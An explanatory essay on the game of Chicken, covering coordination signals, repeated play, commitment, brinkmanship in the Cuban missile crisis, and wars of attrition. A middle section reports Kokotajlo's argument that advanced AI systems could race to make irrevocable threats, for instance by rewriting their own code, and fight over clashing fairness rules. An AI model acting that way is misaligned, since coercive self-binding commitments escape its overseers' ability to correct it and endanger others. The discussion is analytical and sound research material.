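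In two versions of Chicken, 93% and 96% of the designers found a scheme that the robots would follow, but only 18% and 30% found the best fair one. In the Battle of the Sexes, 79% found the best fair scheme, which is to toss a coin. At first, the designers of the Chicken schemes told both robots to yield too often. By the end, they generally did so less often than they could have. They had noticed that the robots would take advantage of too much yielding, but not how much yielding a scheme could include before that happened.

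### When the same two sides meet again

Two drivers who meet repeatedly can take turns winning. Each then gets 9 one time and 3 the next, an average of 6, the same as with a coin toss but with less luck. They would do better by both swerving every time, which earns each of them 7. Taking turns is better only if T + S is greater than 2R, and in the standard table T + S is 12 and 2R is 14. If winning were worth 12 instead of 9, taking turns would average 7.5 and be better. Taking turns is often better at a crossroads too, because when both cars wait, neither gets across.

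If both drivers are supposed to swerve, each could get 9 by cheating, so the prospect of losing points in later rounds has to deter him. The *discount factor*, δ, is the value today of one point in the next round. A driver who cares equally about all rounds but isn't sure there will be another can treat δ as the probability of another round.

Suppose the drivers agree that anyone who goes straight alone must yield in every later round while the other goes straight. A cheat gets 9 once and 3 ever after, and a driver who keeps the agreement gets 7 every time. Keeping it is at least as good if

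7/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 3δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 7 ≥ 9 − 6δ, so δ must be at least 1/3. For other payoffs, the minimum is (T − R)/(T − S).

Both drivers have reason to carry out this punishment. The cheat would rather have 3 than 0, and the victim gets 9. But the victim earned only 7 before, so each driver has an incentive to accuse the other of cheating. If they disagree about who cheated first, both may go straight. They could avoid rewarding the victim by returning after a breach to the mixed equilibrium, in which each gets 5.4. This weaker punishment deters cheating only if δ is at least 5/9.

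A known last round is less of a threat to cooperation in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two rational players who know when the game will end have no reason to cooperate in the last round, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the start. In Chicken, the drivers can agree to swerve together until the last round and then toss a coin to decide who yields. If one of them cheats earlier, he has to yield in the last round. Cheating in the second-to-last round gains him 2 points, but he then gets 3 in the last round instead of an average of 6. If he cares equally about both rounds, he is better off keeping the agreement.

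Taking turns requires even less patience. The drivers play one of the pure equilibria in every round, so neither can gain by breaking the pattern in that round. They are more likely to argue about who wins first. If δ is 1/2, the driver who wins the first round gets the equivalent of 7 a round and the other gets 5.

The drivers also have to start on opposite moves, unlike the pairs of Qwen models that both swerved in one round and both crashed in the next. Suppose each driver goes straight 2/5 of the time until they choose differently, and they take turns from then on. They have a 25% chance of crashing at least once before the turn-taking begins. A single coin toss at the start would remove that risk and settle who wins first.

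### Where people take turns

*Which Way to Cooperate* gives examples of turn-taking outside the laboratory. Makers of baseball cards and film studios stagger their releases to avoid competing directly, and pairs of fish that forage together alternate between the places each prefers. In the paper's own experiment, two players each decided whether to enter, and entering hurt the other player. The value of entering varied, and each player knew only his own value. Players who cooperated took turns when the values were similar, but when the values varied widely, they entered only if their own value was high.

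Taking turns in a standoff wastes an opportunity whenever the side whose turn it is hardly wants the prize and the other side wants it badly. If each side instead enters only when it values the prize above some cutoff, the prize more often goes to the side that values it more. But neither side can see the other's values, so each has to trust the other not to enter for small gains.

In 2016 Andreas Diekmann and Wojtek Przepiorka reported that many groups took turns in a repeated volunteer's dilemma. Taking turns suits that game because a second volunteer adds nothing. In Friedman and colleagues' game of Chicken, swerving together was worth more than taking turns, and many pairs learned to swerve together. People seem fairly good at finding the arrangement that fits the payoffs, at least when they have dozens of rounds and can survive their mistakes.

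### Who can supply the signal

Almost anything visible to both sides can serve as the signal, if neither controls it. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a bystander who steps into a junction to direct traffic when the lights are broken. Drivers obey him although he has no power to punish them, because each expects the others to obey.

*Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) compared several sources of recommendations in a game of Chicken with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. In some sessions, an experimenter spun a spinner that pointed to one of the two pure equilibria. In others, a participant chosen as leader, either by lottery or on merit, wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. Unknown to the players, the experimenters gave the leaders the same random sequence of recommendations that the spinner had produced.

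The spinner alone made the outcome it pointed to more likely. A leader chosen on merit had a significantly stronger effect than the spinner, but a leader chosen by lottery did not. The merit-based leader's advice was as random as the spinner, so players may have followed it because they respected the leader or because they expected others to follow it. The experiment had only two sessions of 10 to 14 people for each source.

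A law can act as a signal too. McAdams and Nadler, in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, argue that a rule can influence people by making one outcome stand out, even if they neither fear a penalty nor respect the authorities. This would explain why a rule about who has priority can work where nobody enforces it.

The same readiness to follow a signal can help someone who wants a fight. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017) let a third party with a stake in the result send a public message to two players in a conflict. Hawkish messages made hawkish play more likely and dovish messages made it less likely, but the third party's incentives had little effect on how the players responded. Two governments choosing a mediator should therefore check what the mediator stands to gain, because they may not allow for those interests once talks begin.

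### Rigged draws, second tosses and last meetings

A side that suspects the signal is rigged may refuse to use it. If a coin lets Row win with probability w, Row expects 3 + 6w, which is less than the 5.4 it would expect from the mixed equilibrium without the coin if w is below 40%. But once the coin has landed, its bias doesn't change Row's best move. If Row has lost and Column is going to go straight, Row still does better to swerve and get 3 than to go straight and get 0. Schelling made the same point about the white line in the middle of a road, which can be a long way off centre before the drivers on the narrower side gain by ignoring it.

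A coin that both sides can watch is also safer because it is easier to check than private recommendations. An honest mediator using Aumann's cards tells a given driver to swerve five times in a row about 13% of the time, so a driver who gets that run can't tell whether the mediator is cheating him. If he decides that the mediator is cheating and goes straight, he may crash into a driver who was told to go straight and trusted the recommendation.

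The loser of a toss also has a reason to ask for another, because he can expect 3 if he accepts the result and 6 from a new toss. The winner would lose 3 on average by agreeing. If the loser threatens to go straight unless they toss again, they are back in a game of Chicken, this time over whether the first toss counts. McAdams and Nadler note that the winner can also lose confidence if he suspects that the loser will ignore the result. The drivers can make a dispute less likely by agreeing beforehand on a single toss and by tossing as late as they safely can, which leaves little time to argue.

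Arrangements that depend on later rounds are weakest when one side expects to leave. A government about to lose an election, or a firm about to close, may value the next round at less than the 1/3 needed to keep both sides swerving. Taking turns fails in a different way. The side whose turn it is to yield still prefers yielding to crashing, but if there is no next round, it will never get its turn to win. It then has a strong reason to claim that the agreement no longer applies and that the other side should yield this time.

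## Committing first, and what happens when both sides commit

Instead of leaving the result to chance, a driver can try to settle it beforehand by making himself unable to yield. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argued that a bargainer can win by giving up an option, as long as he can't get it back and the other side knows he can't. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept $16,000 if pressed. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

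Union leaders can do something similar by stirring up their members before wage talks until the leaders would lose their positions if they accepted less than they asked for. Management then faces a strike that the leaders can no longer prevent.

### The driver without a steering wheel

In 1965, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn gave the best-known example of committing first in Chicken. His "skillful" player gets into the car visibly drunk, wearing very dark glasses, and throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car is going fast. According to the Globe and Mail's *Who’s the chicken in Trump’s high-stakes game?*, Kahn added that this works only if the other driver is watching and doesn't throw out his own wheel at the same time.

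When Row commits first and Column sees it, the solution starts with Column's choice. Row's car can only go straight, so Column swerves, which gets him 3 instead of 0. Row can work this out in advance, so he throws out his wheel and gets 9. Column still has both options but gets a third of what Row gets. Row wins by leaving Column as the last one able to prevent a crash. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns which party to an accident was the last one able to prevent it.

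Column could try to stop Row by announcing that he will go straight whatever Row does. If Row believed him, Row would swerve, and neither would gain by changing his plan, so this too is a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on a threat that Column wouldn't want to carry out. Once Row's wheel is gone, going straight would leave Column 3 points worse off than swerving. Game theorists rule out such threats by looking for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which each player's plan is a best response at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. When Row moves first, the only such equilibrium gives Row 9 points and Column 3.

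### What a commitment needs

Committing first works only if the commitment binds Row, Column learns of it in time and believes it, and Column can still yield.

A penalty for swerving can bind Row as well as a missing wheel can, but only if it is large enough. If Column goes straight, Row loses 3 points by crashing instead of swerving, so a penalty of less than 3 leaves him willing to swerve. A small penalty may even hurt him. Suppose Row loses 1 point whenever he swerves. In the mixed equilibrium, Column now goes straight 60% of the time instead of 40%, the chance of a collision rises from 16% to 24%, and Row's expected payoff falls from 5.4 to 3.6. (Risk dominance again gives the opposite answer and favours Row, by 9 to 4.)

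A large penalty can also fail to bind if somebody can cancel it. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. The third party should accept, because the buyer forfeits nothing if the seller gives in and sells for $16,000. Schelling suggests that the buyer could bet with many people, so that tracking them all down would cost the seller too much.

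If Column doesn't notice the commitment, he will choose as he would have without it. If he goes straight 40% of the time, a driver with no steering wheel crashes in 40% of meetings. A government that stakes its reputation on a demand has the same problem if the talks are secret, since nobody outside them will know if it backs down. So a side with no public to answer to may insist on secrecy, and both sides may insist on it if they fear getting stuck.

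Convincing the other side is harder, because it is easier to bluff than to really commit. Massey (2014) argues in a thesis on bargaining that you may as well bluff if the opponent can't tell the difference. A commitment is therefore more convincing if the other side can inspect it, or if it rests on something less arbitrary than a number. Schelling doubts that a union could convince anyone it was committed to exactly $2.07½ an hour, but it might commit itself to the principle that wages follow the cost of living.

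Column may also be unable to yield because he has already thrown out his own wheel, or unwilling because Row is asking for so much that he would rather crash. If yielding alone were worth −1 to Column instead of 3, Row's commitment would guarantee a collision. A negotiator can sometimes help an opponent out of a rash commitment by finding an interpretation of it that allows a concession. Schelling points out that the negotiator must then avoid treating the concession as a surrender, or the opponent won't make it.

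### When both drivers can commit at once

Now suppose each driver decides whether to throw out his wheel without knowing what the other is doing. If only one does, he gets 9 and the other gets 3. If both do, they crash. If neither does, they toss a coin, which is worth 6 to each.

| | Column doesn't commit | Column commits |
|---|---|---|
| Row doesn't commit | 6, 6 | 3, 9 |
| Row commits | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

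This is Chicken again, with a payoff of 6 in place of 7. By the usual formula, each driver commits with probability (9 − 6)/((9 − 6) + (3 − 0)), or 1/2. Both commit, and so collide, 25% of the time, compared with 16% in the original game. Each driver's expected payoff is 4.5, compared with 5.4 in the original mixed equilibrium and 6 if they had tossed the coin and had no way to commit.

This would be more dangerous without the coin. If two drivers who kept their wheels had to play the original mixed equilibrium instead, each driver would commit with probability 6/11. They would then collide 33% of the time, mostly because both had committed, and their average payoff would be only 4.1.

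The commitment game also has two pure equilibria, in which one driver commits and the other doesn't. *Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) surveys models in which players can remove some of their own options before a game, and reports that the pure equilibria of the original game survive. So the power to commit doesn't settle which driver wins.

In their own model, committing slightly lowers a player's payoff, and players may also give up the right to commit later. In the Stag Hunt, the only outcome left is that both hunt the stag, and they can reach it without committing to anything. If one hunter could have forced the good outcome and chose not to, the other can infer that the first already expects it. That inference relies on both hunters wanting the same thing. In Chicken, each driver wants the other to yield, so one who hasn't committed may have tried to remove his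 steering wheel and failed.

### Commitments that can be broken at a price

Most real commitments are harder to break than a promise, but not impossible to break. A president who makes a public demand can still back down, but may lose votes. Vincent Crawford modelled this in 1982. Two players each demand a share of a pie. If the demands add up to more than the pie, each player privately learns how much he would lose by backing down, then either sticks to his demand or accepts what the other has left him. If both stick, neither gets anything. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises Crawford's most surprising result, which is that every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement when a large loss from backing down is unlikely.

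Players who can usually back down may still fail to reach a deal. Suppose each player has a 30% chance of being unable to back down and otherwise loses nothing by doing so. If both plan to ask for half, one of them could ask for nearly everything instead. He gains almost half the pie if he is stuck and the other isn't, which happens 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). He loses his half if both are stuck, which happens 9% of the time. Otherwise he can still accept the half that the other player left him. Asking for nearly everything is better on average whenever the chance of being stuck is below 50%, so each player has a reason to break an agreement to ask for half.

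When both sides commit and fail to agree, the cause is uncertainty about the cost of backing down. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, studies a version in which both players know the costs from the start and the cost grows with the size of the concession. In every pure equilibrium they agree at once, and a player with a higher cost does better. If backing down costs each player one point for every point he concedes, either can get anywhere from a third to two-thirds of the pie. If the first player's cost rises to three points for every point conceded, he gets between 60% and 80%.

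In that model, the more one player demands, the less the other gains by giving in, so a modest demand is easier to hold to. Dutta shows that this can prevent disagreement even when the players don't know the cost of backing down as they make their demands. The result assumes that the cost could take any value in a range, is the same for both players, and becomes almost known to both before they decide whether to stick to their demands. Two drivers who can only go straight or swerve don't have this protection, because neither can ask for slightly less.

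Dutta's real-life example is a dispute in India over an anti-corruption bill. At first, neither the campaigner Anna Hazare nor the government could be sure which of them the public would support. Hazare then attracted huge crowds and would have lost credibility with them by giving way. The government had won less sympathy, so it had less to lose, and it backed down. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) presents a newer model with no fixed end, in which the players either agree immediately or make incompatible demands and later accept a loss to give ground.

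### Commitment races

If the first driver to commit wins, each wants to commit before the other does. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries that advanced AI systems could be drawn into such a race and commit before they have thought enough.

The argument is about agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how they came to face a choice. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats unless it worries about its reputation. It can therefore control the behaviour of any similar agent that learns of its commitment before making one of its own.

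Which agent commits first depends on what each knows when it commits, not on clock time. Schelling made this point with two people who bargain by letter, where each letter binds its writer when signed but takes days to arrive. The person known to be out of reach has the advantage, because no letter can deter him. Two AI systems might not need letters, because each might predict the other's commitment by reasoning about how the other works. Thinking carefully about an opponent then becomes risky, because an agent that discovers its opponent's commitment will want to yield to it. All the agents would be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early.

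The two sides may also commit to principles that sound reasonable but conflict. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies. One counts it as bullying to demand more than you would get under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains from agreeing. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the two systems meet years later, they go to war.

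The difference between the two rules can be small. Suppose a collision is worth −10 to the motorcyclist and 0 to the truck driver. Under either rule, both swerve in some meetings and the truck driver wins the rest. They both swerve 62.5% of the time under Nash's rule and 73% under the other. If the motorcyclist has bound himself to accept no less than 73%, and the truck driver to allow no more than 62.5%, they crash over a difference worth about 0.4 points to the motorcyclist and 0.2 to the truck driver.

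Kokotajlo doesn't claim this is the likely outcome, and agrees that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. But people are bad at binding themselves. A toddler who threatens to hold her breath until she gets a sweet can't follow through, whereas an AI system might be able to make its threat irrevocable by changing its own code.

### Refusing to respond to a commitment

One reply is that a capable agent needn't be so easy to exploit. It could make its commitments conditional, such as by resolving to go straight unless it finds that the other driver committed first. That prevents a crash, but rewards whoever commits first. It could also ignore commitments altogether, or give in only some of the time, so that the other driver gains nothing by committing. For example, if Row knows that Column will go straight even against a car with no steering wheel, Row gets 0 by throwing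 out his wheel and 3 by keeping it and swerving, so he keeps it.

Some writers on decision theory think agents can get the benefit of committing first without binding themselves to anything. An *updateless* agent follows the plan that would have been best before it learned what it now knows. An ordinary driver who sees his opponent's steering wheel fly out of the window will swerve. An updateless driver may go straight, because fewer opponents will throw out their wheels if he plans to go straight even when they do. He accepts a crash in this race because the same plan lets him win others. This works only if opponents can tell that he would go straight.

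DiGiovanni responds in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* by asking what happens when two such drivers meet. Each refuses to let the other's decision affect his own, since that would weaken his position. They are back in the original game, where both may go straight because each wrongly expects the other to swerve. Updatelessness can protect an agent from a careless commitment, such as one made before it had considered some other fair way to divide things, but not from a gamble that both agents took knowing the danger.

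The same objection applies to any policy of ignoring commitments. Suppose each driver can either ignore the other's commitments and go straight, or respond to them. If only one ignores them, that driver gets 9 and the other gets 3. If both ignore them, they crash, and if both respond, they can toss a coin and average 6 each. These are the same payoffs as in the table for throwing out the wheel, so the mixed equilibrium again has a 25% chance of a collision.

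A fair-minded agent might hope that others will moderate their demands when they see that it refuses unfair ones. DiGiovanni points out that a greedy agent can likewise expect fair-minded agents to adjust to it. The fair-minded agent's hope would be justified if all capable agents came to reason about bargaining in the same way, but they may have learned from different opponents and started with different expectations. DiGiovanni still expects extreme demands to be unusual, because fewer agents will accept them.

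### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence, argues that an agent doesn't need to rush to commit, because another agent's commitment can pressure it only after it learns of that commitment. It can therefore think for as long as it likes, provided it doesn't look at the other agent's commitment before making its own.

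Two agents who both do this could still make incompatible commitments. In the essay's proposal, the damage depends on the size of the mismatch. Suppose two agents divide a pie and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. Without the extra half point, an agent could demand 70% at no risk. It would get 70% if the other asked for only 30%, and otherwise would do no worse than with a more modest demand.

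The scheme keeps losses small only when the mistakes are small. If both sides demand a share of d per cent and follow the same rule, each ends up with 200 − 3d per cent. Each gets 35% if both demand 55%, 20% if both demand 60%, and nothing if both demand two-thirds. The scheme also requires that the thing in dispute be divisible. Drivers on a wide road might each move over by half a lane, but two governments competing over who heads an international agency can't divide the post.

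The author lost confidence within days, first putting the chance that the solution works at 75% and then finding a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to its commitment and yield to opponents that had made themselves immovable without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, since the exception can't have encouraged an opponent that didn't know about it. But if many agents add it, becoming immovable without looking wins after all, and agents again have a reason to race to commit first. The author still thinks the scheme could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

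### A delay before commitments bind

A proposal called Boomerang is meant to make it safe for both drivers to commit. They would register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that timestamps each one. A commitment would become binding only after a fixed period, and the driver who made it could withdraw it before then.

Suppose the delay is one minute. Row registers a commitment to go straight, and Column registers the same commitment a second later, before he has seen Row's. Then:

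1. Both learn that their commitments clash and that Row's came first.
2. Before his minute is up, each submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw his commitment. Only Column, whose commitment takes effect later, may make his decision depend on the other's.
3. Column submits "withdraw if Row keeps his". Row submits "keep".
4. After both deadlines they open the decisions. Row goes straight and gets 9, and Column swerves and gets 3.

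Without the delay, both would have got 0. Column's conditional decision is his best choice whatever Row has sealed, because it earns him 3 if Row keeps his commitment and lets him win 9 if Row withdraws. The decisions have to be secret because otherwise the drivers would race to prove that they meant to keep their commitments, and the first to do so would win. For the same reason, anyone who learns a driver's decision before the deadline can cancel the commitment, so a driver who shows his decision to his opponent lets the opponent cancel it.

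The delay prevents collisions that happen because neither side knew what the other had done, but both sides still race to register first. Registering first is worth 6 points more than registering second, so both will spend money on speed and may register before they have thought about what they want. Column might also keep his commitment despite being second, to gain a reputation for ruthlessness that would help him against later opponents.

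The system's most serious weakness is that a driver can bind himself outside it. If others can verify his commitment and he has no waiting period, he beats everyone who uses the system. He could also announce his decision publicly and pay a trusted agent to submit it under seal, which would make it credible before the deadline. Other users could agree to punish anyone who does this, but punishing would leave the punisher worse off, so each would rather leave it to somebody else. The system would be easiest to set up before anyone knows who will be fastest, since a side that expects to win the race has little reason to accept a delay.

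## Raising the risk or waiting for the other side to yield

A driver who can't commit to going straight can still put pressure on the other driver. He can make a collision more likely while the other holds out, or he can hold out himself and see who gives in first.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

Suppose a collision gives each driver −100 and the other payoffs in the standard table stay the same. Column is going straight, and Row will swerve and get 3 unless he can change Column's mind. Threatening to crash on purpose won't work, because Column knows that carrying out the threat would leave Row 103 points worse off than swerving.

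Row can instead threaten a risk by starting something he can't fully control, which will end in a collision with probability p unless Column swerves. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He later compared it to two climbers near the edge of a cliff. Neither can frighten the other by walking up to the edge if the ground is firm, because nobody believes a climber will jump. But going closer becomes a real threat if the ground is loose, because either of them might slip.

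The risk has to be large enough to make Column swerve. If Column defies the threat, the two collide with probability p and Column gets −100; otherwise Row swerves and Column gets 9. Defiance is therefore worth 9(1 − p) − 100p, or 9 − 109p, on average, while swerving is worth 3. Column should swerve if p is at least 6/109, or about 5.5%.

The risk also has to be small enough for Row to accept, because some opponents won't swerve whatever he does. Suppose half of opponents are this stubborn. Row gets 9 against an opponent who can yield and 3(1 − p) − 100p, or 3 − 103p, against a stubborn one. His average is 6 − 51.5p. He would get 3 by swerving at once, so taking the risk is better only if p is below 5.8%.

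| Opponents who never yield | Smallest risk that moves the others | Largest risk worth threatening |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% | 52% |
| 25% | 5.5% | 17% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| 60% | 5.5% | 3.9% |

Once more than 51.4% of opponents are stubborn, no threat is risky enough to make Column yield and still safe enough for Row to make. Even when half are stubborn, the best threat is barely worth making, because it raises Row's average payoff only from 3 to 3.17 and brings a 2.75% chance of catastrophe. If Column values winning at 10 instead of 9, the threatened risk must be at least 6.4% to make him yield, and Row should not make the threat.

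Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, add two practical requirements for a threat. It should be no larger than necessary, because the disaster may happen by mistake even if the opponent complies. The side making the threat must also be able to remove the danger quickly once the opponent gives in, or the opponent gains nothing by yielding.

### The Cuban missile crisis

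On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy saw photographs of launch sites the Soviet Union was building in Cuba for nuclear missiles. His advisers first considered an air strike on the sites, a wider strike that would also destroy aircraft on the ground, and an invasion. Over the following days, most came to favour a naval blockade. Kennedy announced it on 22 October and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles.

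The blockade was unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself, but it set off events that neither leader could fully control. Dixit and colleagues give several examples:

- The US Navy mostly followed its standard procedures for a blockade, although the defence secretary had told it to use gentler ones.
- General Curtis LeMay sent nuclear bombers beyond their usual turning points towards the Soviet Union without asking Kennedy.
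- An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and a Soviet missile shot down another one over Cuba after a local commander read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended.
- A Soviet submarine captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo when American planes dropped flares nearby. According to a recent account, an officer named Vasili Arkhipov was still outside because a colleague had got stuck in the hatchway with a searchlight. Arkhipov saw an American destroyer signal an apology, and the captain cancelled the order.

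Kennedy thought the chance of war was 20% on the day the blockade began. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors put it between 0.1% and 1%. They reasoned that the Soviets were far weaker and would have to back down. Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates had been right, because his group had not known how much control the leaders were losing.

On 27 October, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, offered the Soviet ambassador a deal. If the Soviets withdrew their missiles and bombers, the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. It would also remove its missiles from Turkey a few months later, if the Soviets kept this part secret. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced the next morning that he would withdraw the missiles, though he seems to have decided to do so before the offer reached him. According to Duck of Minerva's *On the Legitimating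 Effects of Brinksmanship* (2022), the deal also covered American missiles in Italy.

Dixit and colleagues also built a model of the crisis with one step for each of its 13 days. Each day, both sides decide whether to concede. If neither does, nuclear war may follow. The probability of war rises from 1% on the first day to 100% on the last, when an American attack would have gone ahead. Each side knows how bad a war would be for itself but not for the other, and has a 10% chance of being a side that would never concede. In the model, the chance of disaster is nearly 50% on Saturday 27 October and nearly 60% over the whole crisis.

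These figures are rough, because Dixit and colleagues describe the daily risks as informed guesses. The 60% also applies to a standoff that has already lasted a long time. The danger would have looked much smaller at the start, when by their numbers there was only about an 18% chance that both sides would be tough enough to continue past 22 October.

### Whether the crisis was a game of Chicken

Steven Brams says in the mathematics magazine Plus that Chicken is not a good model of the missile crisis. In the ranking he proposes, the best outcome for the United States is an air strike on missiles that the Soviets have refused to withdraw. A government with that ranking isn't playing Chicken, because it would strike if it were certain the other side wouldn't yield.

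Whether the Cuban missile crisis fits the game of chicken depends on what counts as the collision. Nuclear war was the worst outcome for everyone, but several of Kennedy's generals preferred an air strike to the deal he made. Dixit and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat each government as one player. They see each as a coalition whose members wanted different things, and argue that these divisions made the risk believable, since Kennedy could not simply promise that his own side would stay under control.

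The end of the crisis is harder to reconcile with Schelling's theory. In a contest of risk-taking, one side gives way or both are destroyed, but most historians now regard the outcome of 1962 as a compromise. The historian Marc Trachtenberg read transcripts of the White House meetings and found that nobody wanted to keep raising the stakes to win. Fear of an accident may still have pushed both leaders to settle. But the evidence doesn't support the older picture of Kennedy carefully adjusting the risk until Khrushchev gave in.

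*RJISSF Policy Roundtable II 5* points out that Schelling's strategy also assumes a strong possibility of a war nobody intended. The submarine incident makes this easier to believe. But it is one of many alarming incidents that did not lead to war, so we can't tell from it how likely such a war was.

### The war of attrition

In many standoffs, such as strikes and price wars, both sides suffer losses until one gives up, without the risk of a crash. Game theorists call this a *war of attrition*, and Maynard Smith used it to study animals that display at each other until one leaves.

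Let the prize be 6, since winning in the standard table is worth 6 more than yielding alone, and let each side lose 1 for every day the contest lasts. The contest has pure equilibria in which one side gives up immediately because it is sure the other never will, and a mixed equilibrium in which neither side knows when the other will stop.

To find it, suppose Column gives up at a rate of λ a day. In a short time dt, the chance that he gives up is λdt. If Row waits that long, he loses dt and has a λdt chance of gaining 6. He is indifferent between waiting and giving up when 6λ = 1, so λ must be 1/6. By the same reasoning, Row must give up at a rate of 1/6 a day.

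The two sides together give up at a rate of 1/3 a day, so the contest lasts three days on average. Waiting loses them a combined 2 a day, or 6 on average, which is the whole value of the prize. Each side wins half the time, so it gains 3 on average but also loses 3 by waiting. On average, it does no better than if it had given up at once.

However long the two sides have held out, they should expect the contest to last three more days, because they can't recover what they have already lost. About one contest in ten lasts at least a week, and by then each side has lost more than the prize is worth.

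Reducing the daily loss from waiting doesn't reduce the two sides' combined loss. If each side's daily loss is halved to half a point, each gives up at half the rate. The contest then lasts six days on average, so the combined loss still averages 6 points.

Unequal waiting costs lead to the same puzzle as the motorcycle and the truck. Suppose waiting costs Column 2 a day and Row only 1. Row must then give up at a rate of 1/3 per day to keep Column indifferent between waiting and yielding, while Column still gives up at a rate of 1/6. Column therefore wins two-thirds of the time, although his waiting cost is higher.

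### Waiting with a risk of disaster

In a crisis like the one in 1962, the main drawback of waiting is the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose each day of a standoff carries a 1% risk of a collision with a payoff of −100. A driver who waits a day instead of yielding loses about 1 point on average, because a collision is 103 points worse than yielding. Each driver therefore yields at a rate of about 17% a day, almost the same as before. The chance that they collide before either yields is 2.8%, compared with 0.04% when they choose only once.

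A lower daily risk would not reduce the overall chance of a collision. If the daily risk were 0.1%, the drivers would hold out ten times as long, and the overall chance would still be 2.8%. It would also stay the same if the risk rose as the crisis went on, provided both drivers knew how large the risk was at each moment.

Both sides are in much more danger if they underestimate the daily risk. If both believe it is a tenth of its true size, they hold out too long and the chance of a collision rises to 23%. Dixit and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in 1962, and that only the near-disasters of the last two days showed the leaders how dangerous their position was.

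### When each side is unsure of the other's resolve

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why governments ever fight, when fighting harms both sides and they could agree on a settlement instead. Suppose two governments dispute a territory worth 100. Row has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the fighting would do each side damage worth 10. War is then worth 50 to Row and 30 to Column, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave Row between 50 and 70.

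One of Fearon's answers is that each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. Suppose Column doesn't know whether Row's losses in a war would be 10 or 40. If Column offers 50, Row accepts either way, and Column keeps 50. If Column offers only 20, Row accepts if its losses would be high, which leaves Column with 80, but fights if they would be low, which leaves Column with 30. The low offer is better for Column on average whenever Column thinks there is more than a 40% chance that Row's losses would be high. Announcing that its losses would be low won't help Row, because it would announce the same thing if they would be high.

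In a long contest, each side can also learn about the other by watching whether it gives up. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, showed that even a small chance of facing a stubborn opponent can change how both sides behave. In their model, two players divide a sum of money, and each may be a stubborn type who always demands the same share and never accepts less. An ordinary player imitates this type, because once he shows he will compromise, he ends up accepting the other side's demand. The result is a war of attrition in which a player looks more stubborn the longer he holds out.

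Abreu and Gul's players lose by waiting because money is worth less to them later, but the same reasoning works with a daily cost. Return to the contest in which the prize is 6 and waiting costs Row 1 a day and Column 2, and give each side a 1% chance of being stubborn:

1. To keep each other willing to wait, Row must still give up at a rate of 1/3 a day and Column at a rate of 1/6.
2. At that rate, every ordinary Row would have given up after about 14 days. Ordinary Columns would take 28 days.
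3. Column would therefore know by day 14 that Row was never going to yield, and would give up immediately. But an ordinary Row who saw this coming would wait for day 14 instead of giving up shortly before it, which contradicts the first step.
4. The contradiction disappears only if both sides run out of ordinary players on the same day. For that to happen, Column must give up at the very start with a probability of 90%.

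When some players are stubborn, the side that suffers more from waiting usually loses at once, as most people would expect. Without stubborn players, that side wins two-thirds of the time. The effect is stronger when stubborn players are rarer. Column, the side that suffers more, gives up at the start 68% of the time if 10% of players on each side are stubborn, and 99% of the time if one in 10,000 is.

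Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears in their model as stubborn types become very rare. If the players can choose among many possible demands, a player who is twice as impatient as the other gets a third of the money. Asking for more weakens a player's position, because an opponent who would get little by giving in loses little by waiting.

The results depend on what kind of stubbornness the players fear. Later research found that with slightly different stubborn types, the players can agree on almost any division in equilibrium, after a delay of any length. The model explains why reasonable people might pretend to be unreasonable, but I would be wary of using it to predict how a particular dispute will end.

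### Why agreements come at the last minute

If both sides can wait until a deadline without losing anything, neither has much reason to yield early, since the other might yield first. Both wait until the last moment and then play something close to the original game of Chicken, with its 16% chance of a collision.

Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found this pattern in laboratory experiments they published in 1988. Pairs of people had a few minutes to agree on how to divide a prize, and got nothing if they ran out of time. Many agreements came in the final seconds, and some pairs never reached one. Changing the experimental conditions affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing. A lack of progress a day before a deadline is therefore weak evidence that talks will fail.

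Without a deadline, the other side can put off yielding. Kennedy set no deadline in his speech of 22 October 1962, and he worried that the Soviets could simply leave the missiles where they were. Three days later, his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned that "a plateau here is the most dangerous thing". Kennedy's offer of 27 October required an answer within 12 to 24 hours. It is hard to say how much the deadline achieved, since Khrushchev had apparently already made up his mind.

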